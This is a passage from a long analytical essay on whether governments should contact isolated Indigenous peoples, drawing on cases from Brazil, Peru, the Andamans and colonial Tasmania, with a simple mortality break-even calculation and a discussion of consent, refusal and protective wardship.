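A population that isn't growing may be stable, but the rule treats it as one in trouble. Slow growth in a small group is also very hard to detect by this method. Each pixel in the satellite data covers 0.09 hectares, and the researchers discarded single-pixel clearings because most were errors or fallen trees. A group that cleared 0.4 hectares a year would show up as four or five pixels, and growth of a fifth over the period would add about one more.

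The method can also miss decline. The Txapanawa, one of the six groups for which the test found no trend, sought out outsiders in 2014 after suffering attacks and disease. Looking back, the researchers noticed that the group's gardens had been shrinking since 2008. They also acknowledged that a people under pressure may give up gardening and live by hunting, or that some families may move out of view, but they thought neither was likely to change the overall result.

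Later measurements look quite different. The Centro de Trabalho Indigenista, a Brazilian organisation that works to protect isolated peoples, summarised them in a bulletin (CTI, 2025). Isolated peoples in Acre expanded their plantations by 17 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022, and researchers also saw growth in the Javari Valley and among the Moxihatëtëa, a subgroup of the Yanomami. In 2016 Walker, Kesler and Hill had feared for the people who had abandoned a lone Yanomami village near gold-mining camps. If those people were the Moxihatëtëa, they had moved rather than died out.

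The 17 per cent annual growth in gardens is good news, but it also shows that garden size is only a loose measure of population. At that rate the gardens would triple in seven years, and no population grows that fast through births. The people in Acre may have acquired better tools, taken in relatives or begun to farm more. If gardens can grow much faster than the population, they can also stay the same size while it grows. Static gardens are therefore a reason to look more closely at a group, but not enough reason to end its isolation.

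### The Massaco and their tools

The best evidence that isolation can work comes from the Massaco, a people in the Brazilian state of Rondônia whom outsiders named after a local river. They move around their forest and live largely by hunting and gathering, so garden surveys would probably miss them. Funai has followed their traces for more than 35 years, and their territory has had full legal protection since 1998. Uren's *Photographs reveal first glimpse of uncontacted Massaco people in Brazil* reports that Funai believes their number has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250.

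That is growth of about 2 per cent a year, slower than the regrowth after contact that Hamilton and colleagues found, but it didn't follow a collapse. Funai based its estimate on shelters, hunting signs and other traces rather than a census. Still, CTI reports the same pattern in other large and well-guarded forests. Funai's specialists estimate that the Kawahiva of the Pardo River have doubled in number in 25 years, even though outsiders still intrude on their land.

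Every few years, Funai's agents leave machetes and axes in the forest for the Massaco. In February 2024, a camera at one of these places photographed nine men collecting the tools. The men left sharpened stakes behind in case anyone followed. Jair Candor, who leads Funai's expeditions to the Kawahiva, told Mongabay that the tools are meant to keep isolated people at home. They already know metal tools, and when theirs wear out they may go looking for new ones on farms, where they could get shot or catch an infection.

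Rodrigues and colleagues think the Panará probably caught influenza from objects that Funai's contact team had left as gifts, so even metal tools need disinfecting. Leaving gifts also blurs the policy of isolation, because a people that receives steel from the state every few years has some relationship with it. The Massaco now approach the edges of their territory more often, partly because they have more people to feed, and this brings them close to the ranches just outside.

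### A contact that nobody died from

The Txapanawa, whom Funai calls the Xinane people, once lived near the base on the upper Envira that Funai abandoned to drug traffickers. On 13 June 2014, some of their young men walked into Simpatia, an Ashaninka village in Acre, and took machetes, pots and clothing. The schoolteacher radioed for help. Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015) reports that a small Funai team with two interpreters arrived on 26 June, and that three days later seven Txapanawa appeared across the river and spent several hours in the village. By the next day some of them were coughing. They then went back into the forest, where they could have infected everyone at home.

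The first doctor, Douglas Rodrigues, did not arrive until 6 July. He found three of the men two days later, all with fever and a respiratory infection, and treated them with fluids and antibiotics. Funai's team and the health workers then persuaded all seven to stay at the abandoned base until they were well. Rodrigues asked them to come back with their families, and on 26 July a group of 34 began to arrive for vaccinations. Nobody died. A year later Funai reported that they were doing well and that the base was open again.

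Rodrigues thought the Txapanawa had been lucky, because the virus was mild and influenza might have killed many of them. Brazil had no contingency plan for such a contact then, and a doctor arrived more than three weeks after the first visit to the village. But isolation had not kept the Txapanawa safe either. They told the health team that several of their people had died from gunshots, and others from illness with fever, cough and chest pain. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, they decided to seek contact because of these deaths. The Korubo who emerged later that year also reported 13 recent deaths.

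Brazil's only recent large state-planned contact also went well. In March 2019 Funai sent thirty people, including a doctor and six Korubo, to find an isolated Korubo group that was in danger from a conflict with its neighbours. The expedition reached and vaccinated 34 people (Taipei Times, 2019). Rodrigues and colleagues record no deaths in this contact or in those of 2014 and 2015, a marked change from the 1970s. However, the groups were small, and a single serious outbreak could have made the record much worse.

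### The dispute in *Science*

In June 2015, a year after the Txapanawa appeared, *Science* published an editorial by Walker and Hill calling for controlled contact. They argued that isolated populations were "not viable in the long term" because they were small and inbred, had no immunity to outside diseases, and kept having hostile encounters with miners, loggers and hunters whom governments could not keep off their land. They also argued that people would probably not choose isolation if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre or slavery. (Whether a refusal made out of fear still counts as a refusal is a separate question.) They concluded that planned contact was better than waiting for it to happen by accident.

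Feather replied that nobody could plan contact well enough to prevent every death, and that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any such programme because they wanted the resources on the land. John Bodley, an anthropologist whose letter appeared beside Feather's, wrote that the editorial belonged to an argument dating from the nineteenth century between policy "realists", who maintained that tribal peoples could not survive on their own, and "idealists", who wanted to protect their independence. Bodley thought returning to realist policies would mean accepting as inevitable the politics that were degrading the Amazon and driving some isolated tribes to look for food outside their reserves. Bodley argued that the newer rights-based policies were not wrong just because governments were failing to carry them out, and doubted that contact was worthwhile if it meant joining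 the world's poor.

*Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, by the journalist David Hill (not Kim Hill) (2015), was the longest reply, and it disputed the evidence for near-zero mortality. The editorial had cited the Yora, also called the Nahua, as an example, but almost half of them died within six months of contact. This is hard to reconcile with Kim Hill's account, in which most of the deaths came only after the missionaries left, but on either account the Yora are a poor example of safe contact. The editorial also cited contact with the Mashco Piro, which involved only a few individuals.

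David Hill also questioned whether accidents were the main danger. Of the last five sustained contacts with distinct groups in Peru, only the one with the Txapanawa might have begun by accident. Missionaries or priests had played an important part in the other four. In the 1990s loggers and missionaries had contacted the Chitonahua as part of a plan to reach the mahogany along a river, and about a quarter of the Chitonahua had died since. Shell had flown over the Nahua's land and shouted at them through a megaphone. Governments can prevent contacts like these more easily than they can stop smugglers in a forest, since they issue the licences.

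These cases support the fear of misuse, because outsiders had already used contact to open up land. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* accuses Hill and Walker of helping those who want to take tribal land. It also reports that someone later used a remark by Kim Hill to justify a missionary's attempt to reach the Sentinelese, who killed the missionary. Hill and Walker cannot control who quotes them, but a policy that allows contact for a people's own good gives everyone who wants the land a respectable reason to request contact, and officials would have to judge each request under pressure.

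Survival weakens its case by calling outsiders' attempts at contact "always fatal", which was not true of the 2019 expedition. In their satellite study, Walker, Kesler and Hill answered some of the criticism by recommending only well-organised contact and asking governments to secure a people's land as soon as contact is made. Their proposal depends heavily on governments meeting that condition. In 2014 the Brazilian government approved a fifth of the money Funai had requested for finding and protecting isolated groups. David Hill asked why anyone who despaired of Peru's ability to guard a forest would trust it with something as delicate as a first contact.

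### When would contact save lives?

The two sides would have to agree on how deadly each kind of contact is and how likely an accidental one is. Suppose a planned contact kills 10 per cent of the valley's 120 people, or 12 people, and an accidental contact, meaning any contact without a medical team ready, kills 25 per cent, or 30 people. The 12 deaths are certain if the government makes contact now, whereas the 30 deaths happen only if it waits and someone else reaches the valley first.

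Over twenty years, isolation and planned contact lead to the same number of deaths on average if the chance of an accidental contact is 12 in 30, or 40 per cent. If *p* is the chance in any one year, the chance that the valley has no accidental contact in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives a *p* of about 2.5 per cent. Planned contact saves more lives on average than isolation only if the yearly chance is higher than that.

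The answer moves a long way if the death rates change:

| Deaths in a planned contact | Deaths in an accidental contact | Yearly chance of accident at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 43 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | None: waiting always costs fewer lives |

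The 43 per cent is the average decline after contact that Hamilton and colleagues report, and the 4 per cent is the loss among the Northern Ache in 1978. The fourth row shows roughly what happens if the carers leave early.

The policy in the last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. The government leaves the valley alone but keeps vaccines, interpreters and a medical team within reach, so that an accidental contact is no deadlier than a planned one. Feather proposed something close to this, and Brazil came near it with the Txapanawa, though it acted late and was lucky. If such a team can protect people nearly as well as a planned expedition, there is little reason to initiate contact. The case for initiating contact is strongest where a team could not arrive in time, or where people are already dying.

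Nobody knows the yearly chance of an accident precisely. The Pulitzer Center reports that Funai made contact with five isolated groups between 1987 and 2013, and that three more groups came out of isolation in the next 18 months. For the 26 groups that Funai had confirmed by 2015, that works out to about 0.7 per cent a year in the first period and nearly 8 per cent in the second. Including the 78 unconfirmed groups lowers the second figure to below 2 per cent. These rates lie on both sides of the break-even point, and they mix contacts that Funai chose to make with contacts that groups sought themselves. The chance is also far lower in a guarded territory like the Massaco's than in a valley that a road crew will reach in a year.

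A government can also change that chance. If it posts guards and cancels a logging concession, the risk may drop below 2.5 per cent, while closing a base may push it well above that. Contact that an official calls inevitable may therefore depend on how much the government spends on protection.

The calculation also assumes that isolation causes no deaths before contact, which the Txapanawa and Korubo deaths contradict. Suppose that raids and stray infections kill one person in the valley every two years, and that contact would prevent these deaths. Ten people would then die during a twenty-year wait even without an accident, and the break-even chance would fall from 2.5 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent. For a people under attack, contact could save lives even if it went fairly badly. Funai already makes a similar exception for groups in danger, which the 2019 expedition relied on.

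### What the death toll leaves out

The calculation leaves out consent. The 12 people who die in a planned contact die because outsiders chose when to make contact, perhaps despite crossed branches on the path warning them to stay away. Even if waiting would be expected to kill more than 12, the people in the valley would not have agreed to take that risk. Someone who thinks only the total number of deaths matters will accept this, but the UN guidelines do not allow it, because they put a people's choice to stay isolated ahead of efforts to protect its health.

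A low death toll in the first year also would not show whether a people had lost land. The Korubo groups that came out of isolation in 2014 and 2015 asked to live with relatives who had been in contact since 1996, and some of the Txapanawa settled near a government post. Both had good reasons, but a people that gathers around a clinic leaves much of its forest empty, and David Hill warned that companies would move into land that newly contacted peoples had left.

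Contact continues to affect people's health after the first year. After the Korubo moved in with their relatives, malaria rose to 150 cases a year in a population of 80, and health workers did not bring it down until early 2017. CTI reports that two Korubo children died of preventable causes, such as diarrhoea and flu, within three months. One belonged to the group that the 2019 expedition had vaccinated without any deaths.

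The survivors are also much safer from attacks by outsiders, who went out at least ten times between 1965 and 1997 to hunt the Korubo. The Korubo killed 25 intruders over the same period. Pulitzer Center's *‘We Want Starlink’* (2025) puts the population of the four contacted villages at 127, up from the 60 people who settled there after the contacts of 1996, 2014 and 2015, although some of the increase may come from the group contacted in 2019. The villagers buy boats, phones and metal pots with wages and government payments, and sellers sometimes cheat them. Game has become scarce because the villages no longer move.

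Sydney Possuelo, who led the 1996 contact, now says that newly contacted people come to depend on those who used to hunt them. The Korubo whom the reporters met complained that they catch diseases when they travel to the city for treatment, and they want a proper clinic with a doctor in the village. One of them, Txitxopi, wants an internet connection so that families can find out whether a relative in the city hospital is recovering.

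## Can a people refuse contact without knowing what it refuses?

The Korubo who live in contact can say which parts of the outside world they want, because they have seen some of it. A people still in isolation has seen far less. It may know about chainsaws and guns but not about vaccines, courts or the law that closes its land to loggers. Telling it about these would require contact, so outsiders seem to have to either accept an uninformed refusal or inform the people without their consent.

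### What makes a refusal valid?

A doctor normally needs a patient's consent before operating. That consent is valid only if the patient has the relevant information, can weigh it, and decides without coercion. Informed refusal means saying no while knowing what one is refusing.

Isolated adults can weigh a decision as well as anyone else. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a whole group has decided anything, because they don't know who took part or whether anyone objected. It is doubtful that a group can decide freely when armed loggers are nearby. Being informed is the condition that isolated peoples most obviously fail to meet.

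Hill and Walker predict that isolated peoples would choose contact if they knew it was safe, but it is unclear who could tell them. Forest Peoples Programme called it illusory to think that anyone could supply "full information" before a first contact. People who have never seen a T-shirt would have to understand an extractive economy and the aims of the missionaries, oil companies and officials who wanted to meet them. That is a good objection, but if nobody can explain enough for a people to accept contact knowingly, a people that refuses doesn't know what it is turning down either.

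A refusal can bind outsiders even when it is uninformed. A surgeon needs permission to operate, and a patient who shakes her head before hearing the diagnosis hasn't given it. Her ignorance is a reason to explain the diagnosis, but it doesn't allow the surgeon to operate. Similarly, when an isolated people lays crossed branches on a path to keep outsiders away, the outsiders don't have permission to enter, however little that people knows about medicine.

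Their ignorance does weaken the separate claim that they really want isolation, because crossed branches don't show what they would choose if they knew more. A doctor who could easily have explained the diagnosis but didn't would also have wronged the patient. Explaining to isolated peoples what they are refusing is neither easy nor safe. Mill could warn the man at the bridge without harming him, but warning an isolated people requires contact, which can kill them.

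### Arrows, flight and coconuts

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, which India governs as part of the Andaman Islands. They probably number between 50 and 150. No outsider speaks their language, so others can infer their wishes only by watching how they behave, mostly on the beach.

In January 1880 Maurice Vidal Portman, a British colonial officer, landed on North Sentinel Island with an armed party, and the islanders fled into the forest. After some days his men caught an elderly couple and four children and took them to Port Blair, the colonial capital. They soon fell ill, and the couple died. Portman sent the children home with presents, and they may have carried the infection back with them. He later admitted that the British had only made the islanders more frightened and hostile.

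Other peoples in the Andamans had equally good reasons to fear the British. The Onge of Little Andaman killed eight sailors in 1867, according to Minority Rights Group, and a punitive expedition then killed seventy Onge, about a tenth of the population. Disease spread after relations became friendly, and the number of Onge fell from 670 in 1901 to about 100 in 2006.

Indian officials began leaving gifts on North Sentinel in the 1960s. The islanders often shot arrows in response. In 1974 they shot a film crew's director in the thigh. They then speared and buried a live pig the crew had left, but took the coconuts and cooking pots. On 4 January 1991 several islanders waded out to a boat and took coconuts, eventually from the visitors' hands. A youth drew his bow at one of the visitors, but a woman pushed him and the arrow missed. A second friendly meeting followed that February.

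India gave up these expeditions later in the 1990s because of the risk of an epidemic, according to The Conversation's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*. It now forbids outsiders to approach the island. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there anyway. During an early visit to the beach, an arrow hit the Bible he was carrying. He went back, and the islanders killed him.

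An arrow is the clearest of these signs. It means that a particular visitor should leave, and Chau had no excuse for misunderstanding it. But it does not show what the archer would think of a doctor, whom he cannot tell from a kidnapper. Flight is even weaker evidence, because someone who runs from armed strangers may still want a steel knife.

The islanders' acceptance of coconuts shows that their hostility varied with what visitors did and with who was on the beach, since the youth and the woman who pushed him evidently disagreed. But taking a coconut is not agreeing to regular visits, and nobody could have explained to the islanders that the person holding it out might have influenza. Their lack of information matters much more when they accept coconuts than when they shoot arrows, because outsiders who rely on an acceptance are treating it as permission.

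The Conversation's article goes further and calls it presumptuous to describe the islanders' behaviour as "choice", an idea that may make little sense outside individualistic societies. That seems too sceptical, since people can choose to drive strangers away without having a theory of individual autonomy. The article's better point is that how people treat trespassers is poor evidence of what they want from the rest of the world.

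Indian officials can't claim to know that either. They brought coconuts for decades, then stopped within a few years of the islanders first taking them by hand, and had no way to tell the islanders why. Stopping was probably right, given what outside diseases did to the Onge. But the government made that decision, on health grounds, and it only partly matches what the islanders had done.

### Is fear a reason to stay away?

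Walker and colleagues report "a unanimous consensus" among the people they interviewed after contact that groups stay isolated mostly because they fear extermination and slavery. The researchers add that people want steel machetes and axes and crave new ideas and opportunities. If this is right, many isolated peoples may be staying away because they misjudge outsiders' intentions, a mistake that a friendly team could correct.

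These interviews deserve some weight, because few researchers have asked people why they stayed isolated. But they leave out people who died during contact and groups that met outsiders and withdrew again. People who now depend on outsiders for medicine and tools may also remember their old life as worse than it was, or say what a visitor seems to want to hear. And the Massaco's sharpened stakes suggest that people can want tools from outsiders without wanting their company.

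Even if fear is the main reason for refusing contact, it is a good reason if the danger is real. Oropeza (2026), in *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato*, describes three Awá in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, the sisters Amakaria and Jakarewyj and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa, who used to hide when they heard chainsaws. They caught influenza and tuberculosis in the forest and became too weak to hunt. About eleven years ago, Awá from a settled community found them among trees that loggers had marked for felling and told them to come along or the loggers would kill them. "We were cornered," Irahoa said afterwards.

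These three understood their situation. Someone who stays indoors because there are gunmen in the street has made a sensible decision, but the gunmen have left her few other options. The remedy is to remove the gunmen rather than persuade her to come out.

A false belief about present danger is a different matter. If the Sentinelese shoot at boats because they expect another Portman, they are wrong about the Indian government, which has no plans to abduct anyone, and they might behave differently if they knew this. But they would still be right that contact would probably lead to deaths. The old couple Portman abducted died of an illness, and a well-meaning visitor could bring one just as easily as a kidnapper.

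Outsiders can correct some of an isolated people's false beliefs without meeting them. In the 1980s and 1990s, loggers and ranchers apparently killed all but one man of a tribe in Rondônia. *Why Revealing Uncontacted Tribes May Help Save Them* (Wallace, 2018) describes how Funai guarded the man's forest and left him seeds and tools. He ran from the officials, but he also signalled to them to avoid the pits he had dug to trap animals and intruders. He seems to have learned from their conduct that they meant him no harm, and he still didn't want to meet them. He lived alone until his death in 2022.

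This is about as close to an informed refusal as anyone could expect from a person in isolation. Felipe Milanez, a researcher who had visited the area, objected to calling the man a recluse because "he didn't choose to live alone". It is true that he had no say in becoming the last of his people, but for more than twenty years he repeatedly decided not to join another people.

Walker and colleagues accept that if an isolated people refuses peaceful contact, governments should protect its land instead. So they disagree with their critics partly about whether outsiders may go and ask. Offering contact in person can cause an epidemic even if the people refuse, so asking already exposes them to much of the risk they would be entitled to refuse.

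### Can contact be undone?

When nobody can tell what a people wants, it seems sensible to prefer the mistake that is easier to correct. A people that stays isolated this year can still make contact next year, but if contact brings measles that kills half its elders, the loss is permanent. This reversibility argument makes isolation the default. Forest Peoples Programme relies on something like it when it asks outsiders to give isolated peoples "the space and time to decide their own future".

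The argument that isolation preserves a people's ability to choose later is weaker than it looks where people are dying, because only those who survive can make that choice. A woman who bleeds to death in childbirth because no doctor may approach has lost every option she had, even if her people still have theirs. If their numbers keep falling, they will eventually lose their options too.

Contact is also more reversible than the argument assumes, since whole peoples have withdrawn from it. In February 2025 a young man from an isolated group walked into Bela Rosa, a small community on the Purus River in Brazil, carrying two pieces of wood. The residents thought he wanted fire and tried to show him how a lighter worked. He went back to the forest the next day. A visit like that needn't end a people's isolation, though it could if the visitor took a virus home.

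The case of the Awá who came out in November 2026 is harder to interpret. On 16 November, about twenty of them, adults and children, approached a Funai post and the Guajajara village of Tawari, in a territory that illegal intruders have been entering for decades. They got yams and took them back into the forest, and Rao reports that they kept appearing over the following days. The government sent health workers and set up an emergency team. *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes the government's official note, which described its aim as letting isolated peoples stay isolated "if that is their decision". According to ABC News, the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples cautioned that a brief encounter need not mean the group had given up its isolation.

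Sarah Shenker of Survival International worried that the Awá had felt forced to ask for help, and given what happened to Irahoa's family, she may well be right. Still, she takes their decades of avoidance as a clear sign of what they want and their approach as a sign of pressure. If every approach counts as desperation, an isolated people has no way to choose contact. Loggers can drive people out of a forest, but they can also frighten people who would rather trade into staying hidden, so pressure makes both approach and avoidance harder to interpret.

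The reversibility argument also depends on somebody noticing when a people changes its mind. A group in the Amazon can walk to a village, as the Awá did. The Sentinelese use their canoes close to shore, and the nearest town is on another island. In Down To Earth's *What ails the Jarawa people in the Andamans?*, a debate about their neighbours, one contributor remarked that there was no policy yet for learning anything about them, only for keeping outside threats away. If the islanders wanted the boats to return, they would have trouble telling officials whose job is to keep boats away.

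Isolation is therefore a reasonable default for a people whose population is not declining and whose land is guarded, provided that someone is ready to respond if they approach outsiders. The case for isolation weakens with each of these conditions that is not met.

### Children and dissenters

Even a well-founded default applies to people who had no part in the decision. Children in isolation didn't choose it, and an adult who wants to leave may have nobody outside to turn to. Parents everywhere decide how their children grow up, but in most countries a court can overrule them, for example to order a blood transfusion they have refused. A court can't do that for a child whom no official is allowed to approach.

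Officials don't always listen even when they can. In March 2013, attackers in Ecuador carried off two Taromenane sisters, aged about six and two. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the state took steps to keep them safe and healthy, but it also let the sisters be separated and, at first, left in the care of the people who had attacked their group. Officials made decisions about the girls' future without considering their opinions. When one of them later became pregnant, the health services examined and treated her without taking her wishes into account.

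Ecuador had a duty to respect the isolation of a people who could not speak to it, yet it ignored the two girls from that people who could. It could not simply have sent them home, because they might have carried an infection with them and the attackers had killed many of the people they lived with. Contact was irreversible for these two children, and the only self-determination left to them was a say in where and with whom they lived.

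In Brazil, the sharpest dispute about members of a group is over infanticide. Muwaji belonged to the Suruwahá, a people whom missionaries had contacted around 1980. Her daughter had cerebral palsy, and by custom the community would not have let the girl live. Muwaji refused to give her up and, with missionaries' help, took her to a city for treatment. In 2007 a federal deputy, Henrique Afonso, introduced a bill that became known as Muwaji's law. It would have required anyone who knew that such a practice endangered an Indigenous child to report it, and allowed the authorities to remove the child. The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version in 2015 and sent it to the Senate.

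The bill's supporters argue that a child's right to life can't depend on which people she is born into. They point out that mothers like Muwaji themselves disagree with the custom, so a government that stays out in the name of culture sides with the community against them. Opponents, including Brazil's association of anthropologists, answer that the practice is rare and declining, that existing law protects children, and that the bill would brand whole peoples as child-killers and encourage missionaries to take children away. The anthropologist Rita Segato, who spoke against the bill in Congress, thought the state should give communities enough security to argue over their customs and change them from within.

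The supporters are right that Muwaji's refusal counts for as much as her community's custom. Kymlicka's reluctance to let groups use their rights against their own members also applies most strongly here. That doesn't mean the state should go looking for such cases among isolated peoples, since an expedition sent to rescue one child could start an epidemic that kills others. But a government can make sure that a woman who leaves with her child finds a doctor and somewhere safe to stay, and that nobody sends her back against her will.

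### When does protection become confinement?

The Jarawa live on South and Middle Andaman, in a forest reserve now surrounded by settlers' villages. They avoided or attacked outsiders until the late 1990s, when they began to visit the settlements in daylight, apparently without hostile intent. *From dangerous to endangered* (Pandya, 2007) reports that they came out 172 times in 1998 but only 16 times in 2005.

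Many outsiders thought they knew why. Settlers told Vishvajit Pandya, an anthropologist whom the islands' administration had asked to study the group, that the Jarawa must be hungry. The islands' member of parliament, Manoranjan Bhakta, complained in 2005 that the government was keeping the Jarawa as "museum pieces". He said that they spoke Hindi and that some of their children had asked a teacher to let them into the school.

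Pandya asked some Jarawa whether they wanted schooling for their children. They replied that outsiders were always doing something with paper, but their own children needed to learn to find things in the forest. Members of another group said that living in a settlement would cut them off from the changing seasons and winds and the foods that came with them. A settler in the Down To Earth debate said that seven or eight Jarawa would accompany a patient to hospital because they liked the food there. But Pandya saw relatives bring their own food to the hospital and ask when the patient could leave.

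By then the Jarawa knew roughly what they were refusing. They had seen the road, the school and the hospital ward. They came out for medical treatment on their own initiative, took bananas, and got lifts in the administration's vehicles when it suited them. They also threatened to cut off poachers' ears if they came back with traps, and handed other poachers over to the police. Walker and colleagues' view that isolated people want tools and trade fits some of this behaviour, but the Jarawa wanted those things without the rest of settlement life. The elders admitted that the younger boys weren't keen on forest work, so the next generation may decide differently.

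India's policy since 2004 has been to protect the Jarawa from contact while they are "not physically, socially, and culturally prepared" for it. That leaves officials to judge whether the Jarawa are ready. Police and welfare staff stood along the Andaman Trunk Road, which cuts through the reserve, and moved any Jarawa who appeared there back into the forest or drove them away. Sekhsaria, in *Jarawa Excursions*, describes 44 police camps around the reserve with about 400 officers, and says their job gradually became confining the Jarawa, who had once roamed the whole island.

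The officials had real dangers to deal with. Reports of sexual abuse and drugs followed the end of hostilities, and tourists stopped to feed and photograph the Jarawa. But most of these dangers came with the road. Outlook India's *A Plebiscite?* reports that the Supreme Court ordered it closed in 2002 and the administration ignored the order. *Convoys through an Andaman tribal reserve raise questions on enforcement* (Khergamker, 2026) reports that convoys were still driving through the reserve in March 2026. Moving a few hundred Jarawa out of sight hardly affected the settlers, who would have lost a great deal if the road had closed.

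Whether a reserve protects or confines people depends largely on whom the guards turn back. A guard who stops a poacher is protecting the Jarawa, but one who sends a young Jarawa man back into the forest because officials consider him unprepared is confining him, even if he would probably come to harm in town. The guard might be right to stop him briefly and warn him, as Mill would stop someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. The guard can give that warning because the young man understands Hindi and has visited the town before.

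The puzzle about information mostly no longer applies to the Jarawa, because outsiders can ask them what they want without starting a first contact. Outsiders have been slow to do this well. A member of parliament who visited the reserve told Outlook India that he "got the sense that they want to integrate", while Pankaj Sekhsaria asked in the same article whether anyone had the language or the institutions to find out. According to Shrivastava's *Jarawas*, an expert panel later advised the government not to change its policy until researchers had studied the Jarawa's concerns and aspirations.

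The Jarawa population has grown from about 235 in 1998 to more than 400 by the time of the Down To Earth debate, although the first official count came only in 2003. In January 2025 the administration gave voter cards to 19 of them (PTI, *Andaman’s ‘primitive’ Jarawa tribe members feature in voter list*, 2025). Activists called this a publicity stunt to distract from plans to industrialise the islands (Muzaffar, *Voter IDs for reclusive tribe 'publicity stunt', say experts*, 2025). The Jarawa share their single member of parliament with several hundred thousand settlers, most of whom want the road to stay open.

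## What did official guardians do to the peoples in their charge?

The Jarawa have never lived under full wardship. Inside their forest, they decide for themselves where to camp, whom to marry and how to bring up their children. Governments appointed officials to protect many other peoples, and those officials made these decisions for them. Records from Tasmania, the Andamans, mainland Australia, the United States and Brazil show what the guardians intended and what happened to their wards.

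### Exile to Flinders Island

By a cautious estimate, about 6,000 Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British began to settle it in 1803. They had kept its grasslands open by regular burning. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) describes how the Crown took this land and granted it to settlers, who stocked it with sheep. By the late 1820s the colonists and Aboriginal people were at war, and by the early 1830s officials knew of only about 300 Aboriginal survivors.

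In 1829 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur appointed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, to win over Tasmania's Aboriginal people. Robinson spent most of the next five years travelling around the island with Aboriginal guides, who went ahead and persuaded each group to meet him. He promised food, clothing and a place where settlers could not attack them. Stevens (2017), in *'Me Write Myself'*, argues that the groups agreed to leave for only a season or two. Arthur wrote in 1831 that even if the exiles pined away, it was better for them to die that way, while the government treated them kindly.

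Robinson began out of compassion and gave up a comfortable living to do the work, according to the Australian Dictionary of Biography's *George Augustus Robinson (1791–1866)*. As he succeeded, he grew less patient with the people he was collecting and more interested in his pay. He could also be dishonest. In November 1830 he got one small group onto an island by telling them white men were coming to shoot them all, while pretending to be afraid for his own life. The danger to the group was partly real, since Arthur had more than 2,200 armed men sweeping the settled districts that spring.

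The first commandants on Flinders Island behaved like jailers. In January 1832, women who had lived with seal hunters, many as captives, planned to kill the Europeans, take their boat and free other women on nearby islands. Someone warned the sergeant in charge, who locked up twenty of the men with little food or water. A year later the government moved the exiles to Wybalenna, a new site on the island. They had been building their own airy shelters around a fire, but at Wybalenna they had to live in a crowded terrace of small, badly ventilated rooms.

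Byard and Maxwell-Stewart count 161 deaths at the settlement between 1832 and 1841, and only seven children born there who reached their first birthday. The population shrank by an average of 17.4 per cent a year. Robinson took charge in October 1835 and improved the food and housing. The population fell by only 3.5 per cent in 1836, but by 37.5 per cent in 1837, when influenza arrived.

The historian Peter Dowling examined the records and found that the exiled Aboriginal Tasmanians had died of tuberculosis or of lung infections that tuberculosis made worse, according to a review of his book in The Conversation. Colonists liked to say that they had died of sadness. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart studied outbreaks of lung disease at five places where officials held Aboriginal Tasmanians, and found that between 16 and 55 per cent of the residents died, although all five places had European rations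 and doctors. Women of childbearing age at Wybalenna averaged 0.028 births a year, about a quarter of what a stable population would have needed. Venereal disease and the shock of exile probably both contributed to the low birth rate.

Robinson also tried to replace the exiles' culture with that of English villagers. He gave them new names, opened a school, and held markets to teach them the value of property. In 1839 he left for a better-paid post as chief protector of Aboriginal people around what is now Melbourne.

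Stevens objects to histories that portray the exiles as helpless people waiting to die. They wrote a newspaper, sermons and letters, and insisted that they were free. In *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria, 17 February 1846*, eight of them reminded the Queen that they had given up their country under an agreement and kept their side of it. They asked her not to send back a former superintendent, Henry Jeanneret, who had carried pistols, withheld rations and jailed people "because we would not be his slaves". Eleven exiles had died during his time there. After an inquiry the government dismissed Jeanneret, and in 1847 it moved the survivors back to the main island. National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* gives 47 survivors out of 134 exiles, but 134 must be too low if Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's count of deaths is right.

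### The Andaman Homes

In the 1860s the Government of India rejected a plan to take more land from the Great Andamanese, partly because it looked too much like what the British had done in Tasmania. The Great Andamanese were ten related tribes on the largest of the Andaman Islands, where the British had founded a penal colony in 1858. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the colony's first superintendent wanted to show that his intentions were friendly, but relations broke down within a few years.

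From 1863 the government built a series of Andaman Homes, where the islanders could stay and receive food. E. H. Man, who ran them for four years, explained in *Andaman Islanders* that the Homes were meant to establish "more cordial relations" between the two peoples. Some of the first residents were captives, but many later ones came and went as they liked, so these wards were freer than the exiles on Flinders Island.

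The officers in charge left much of the daily running to convicts. The Andamanese believed the convicts could influence the superintendent, and brought them leaves and canes from the forest when ordered to. Convicts mistreated the men and had sex with the women, and syphilis spread among the tribes. Jeremiah Homfray, the officer then in charge, seems never to have thought of guarding against it. In 1877 convicts from Madras brought measles. A British official who was there wrote in *Indian Antiquary Vol 58* that the Andamanese had been far more numerous before the outbreak than at the 1901 census.

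That census found 625 Great Andamanese, down from perhaps 5,000 in the late eighteenth century. According to Survival International, about 150 babies were born in the Homes and none lived past age two. In 2020 there were 59 Great Andamanese. The government seems to have sincerely wanted good relations, but its efforts brought the islanders into regular contact with a prison full of infectious people.

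### The Australian protection acts

Most white Australians in the late nineteenth century expected Aboriginal people to die out, and the colonies passed laws to look after them in the meantime. Victoria set up a protection board in 1869. By 1911 the Northern Territory and every state except Tasmania had a protection law, according to *Bringing them Home* (1997), the report of the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's national inquiry into the removal of Aboriginal children.

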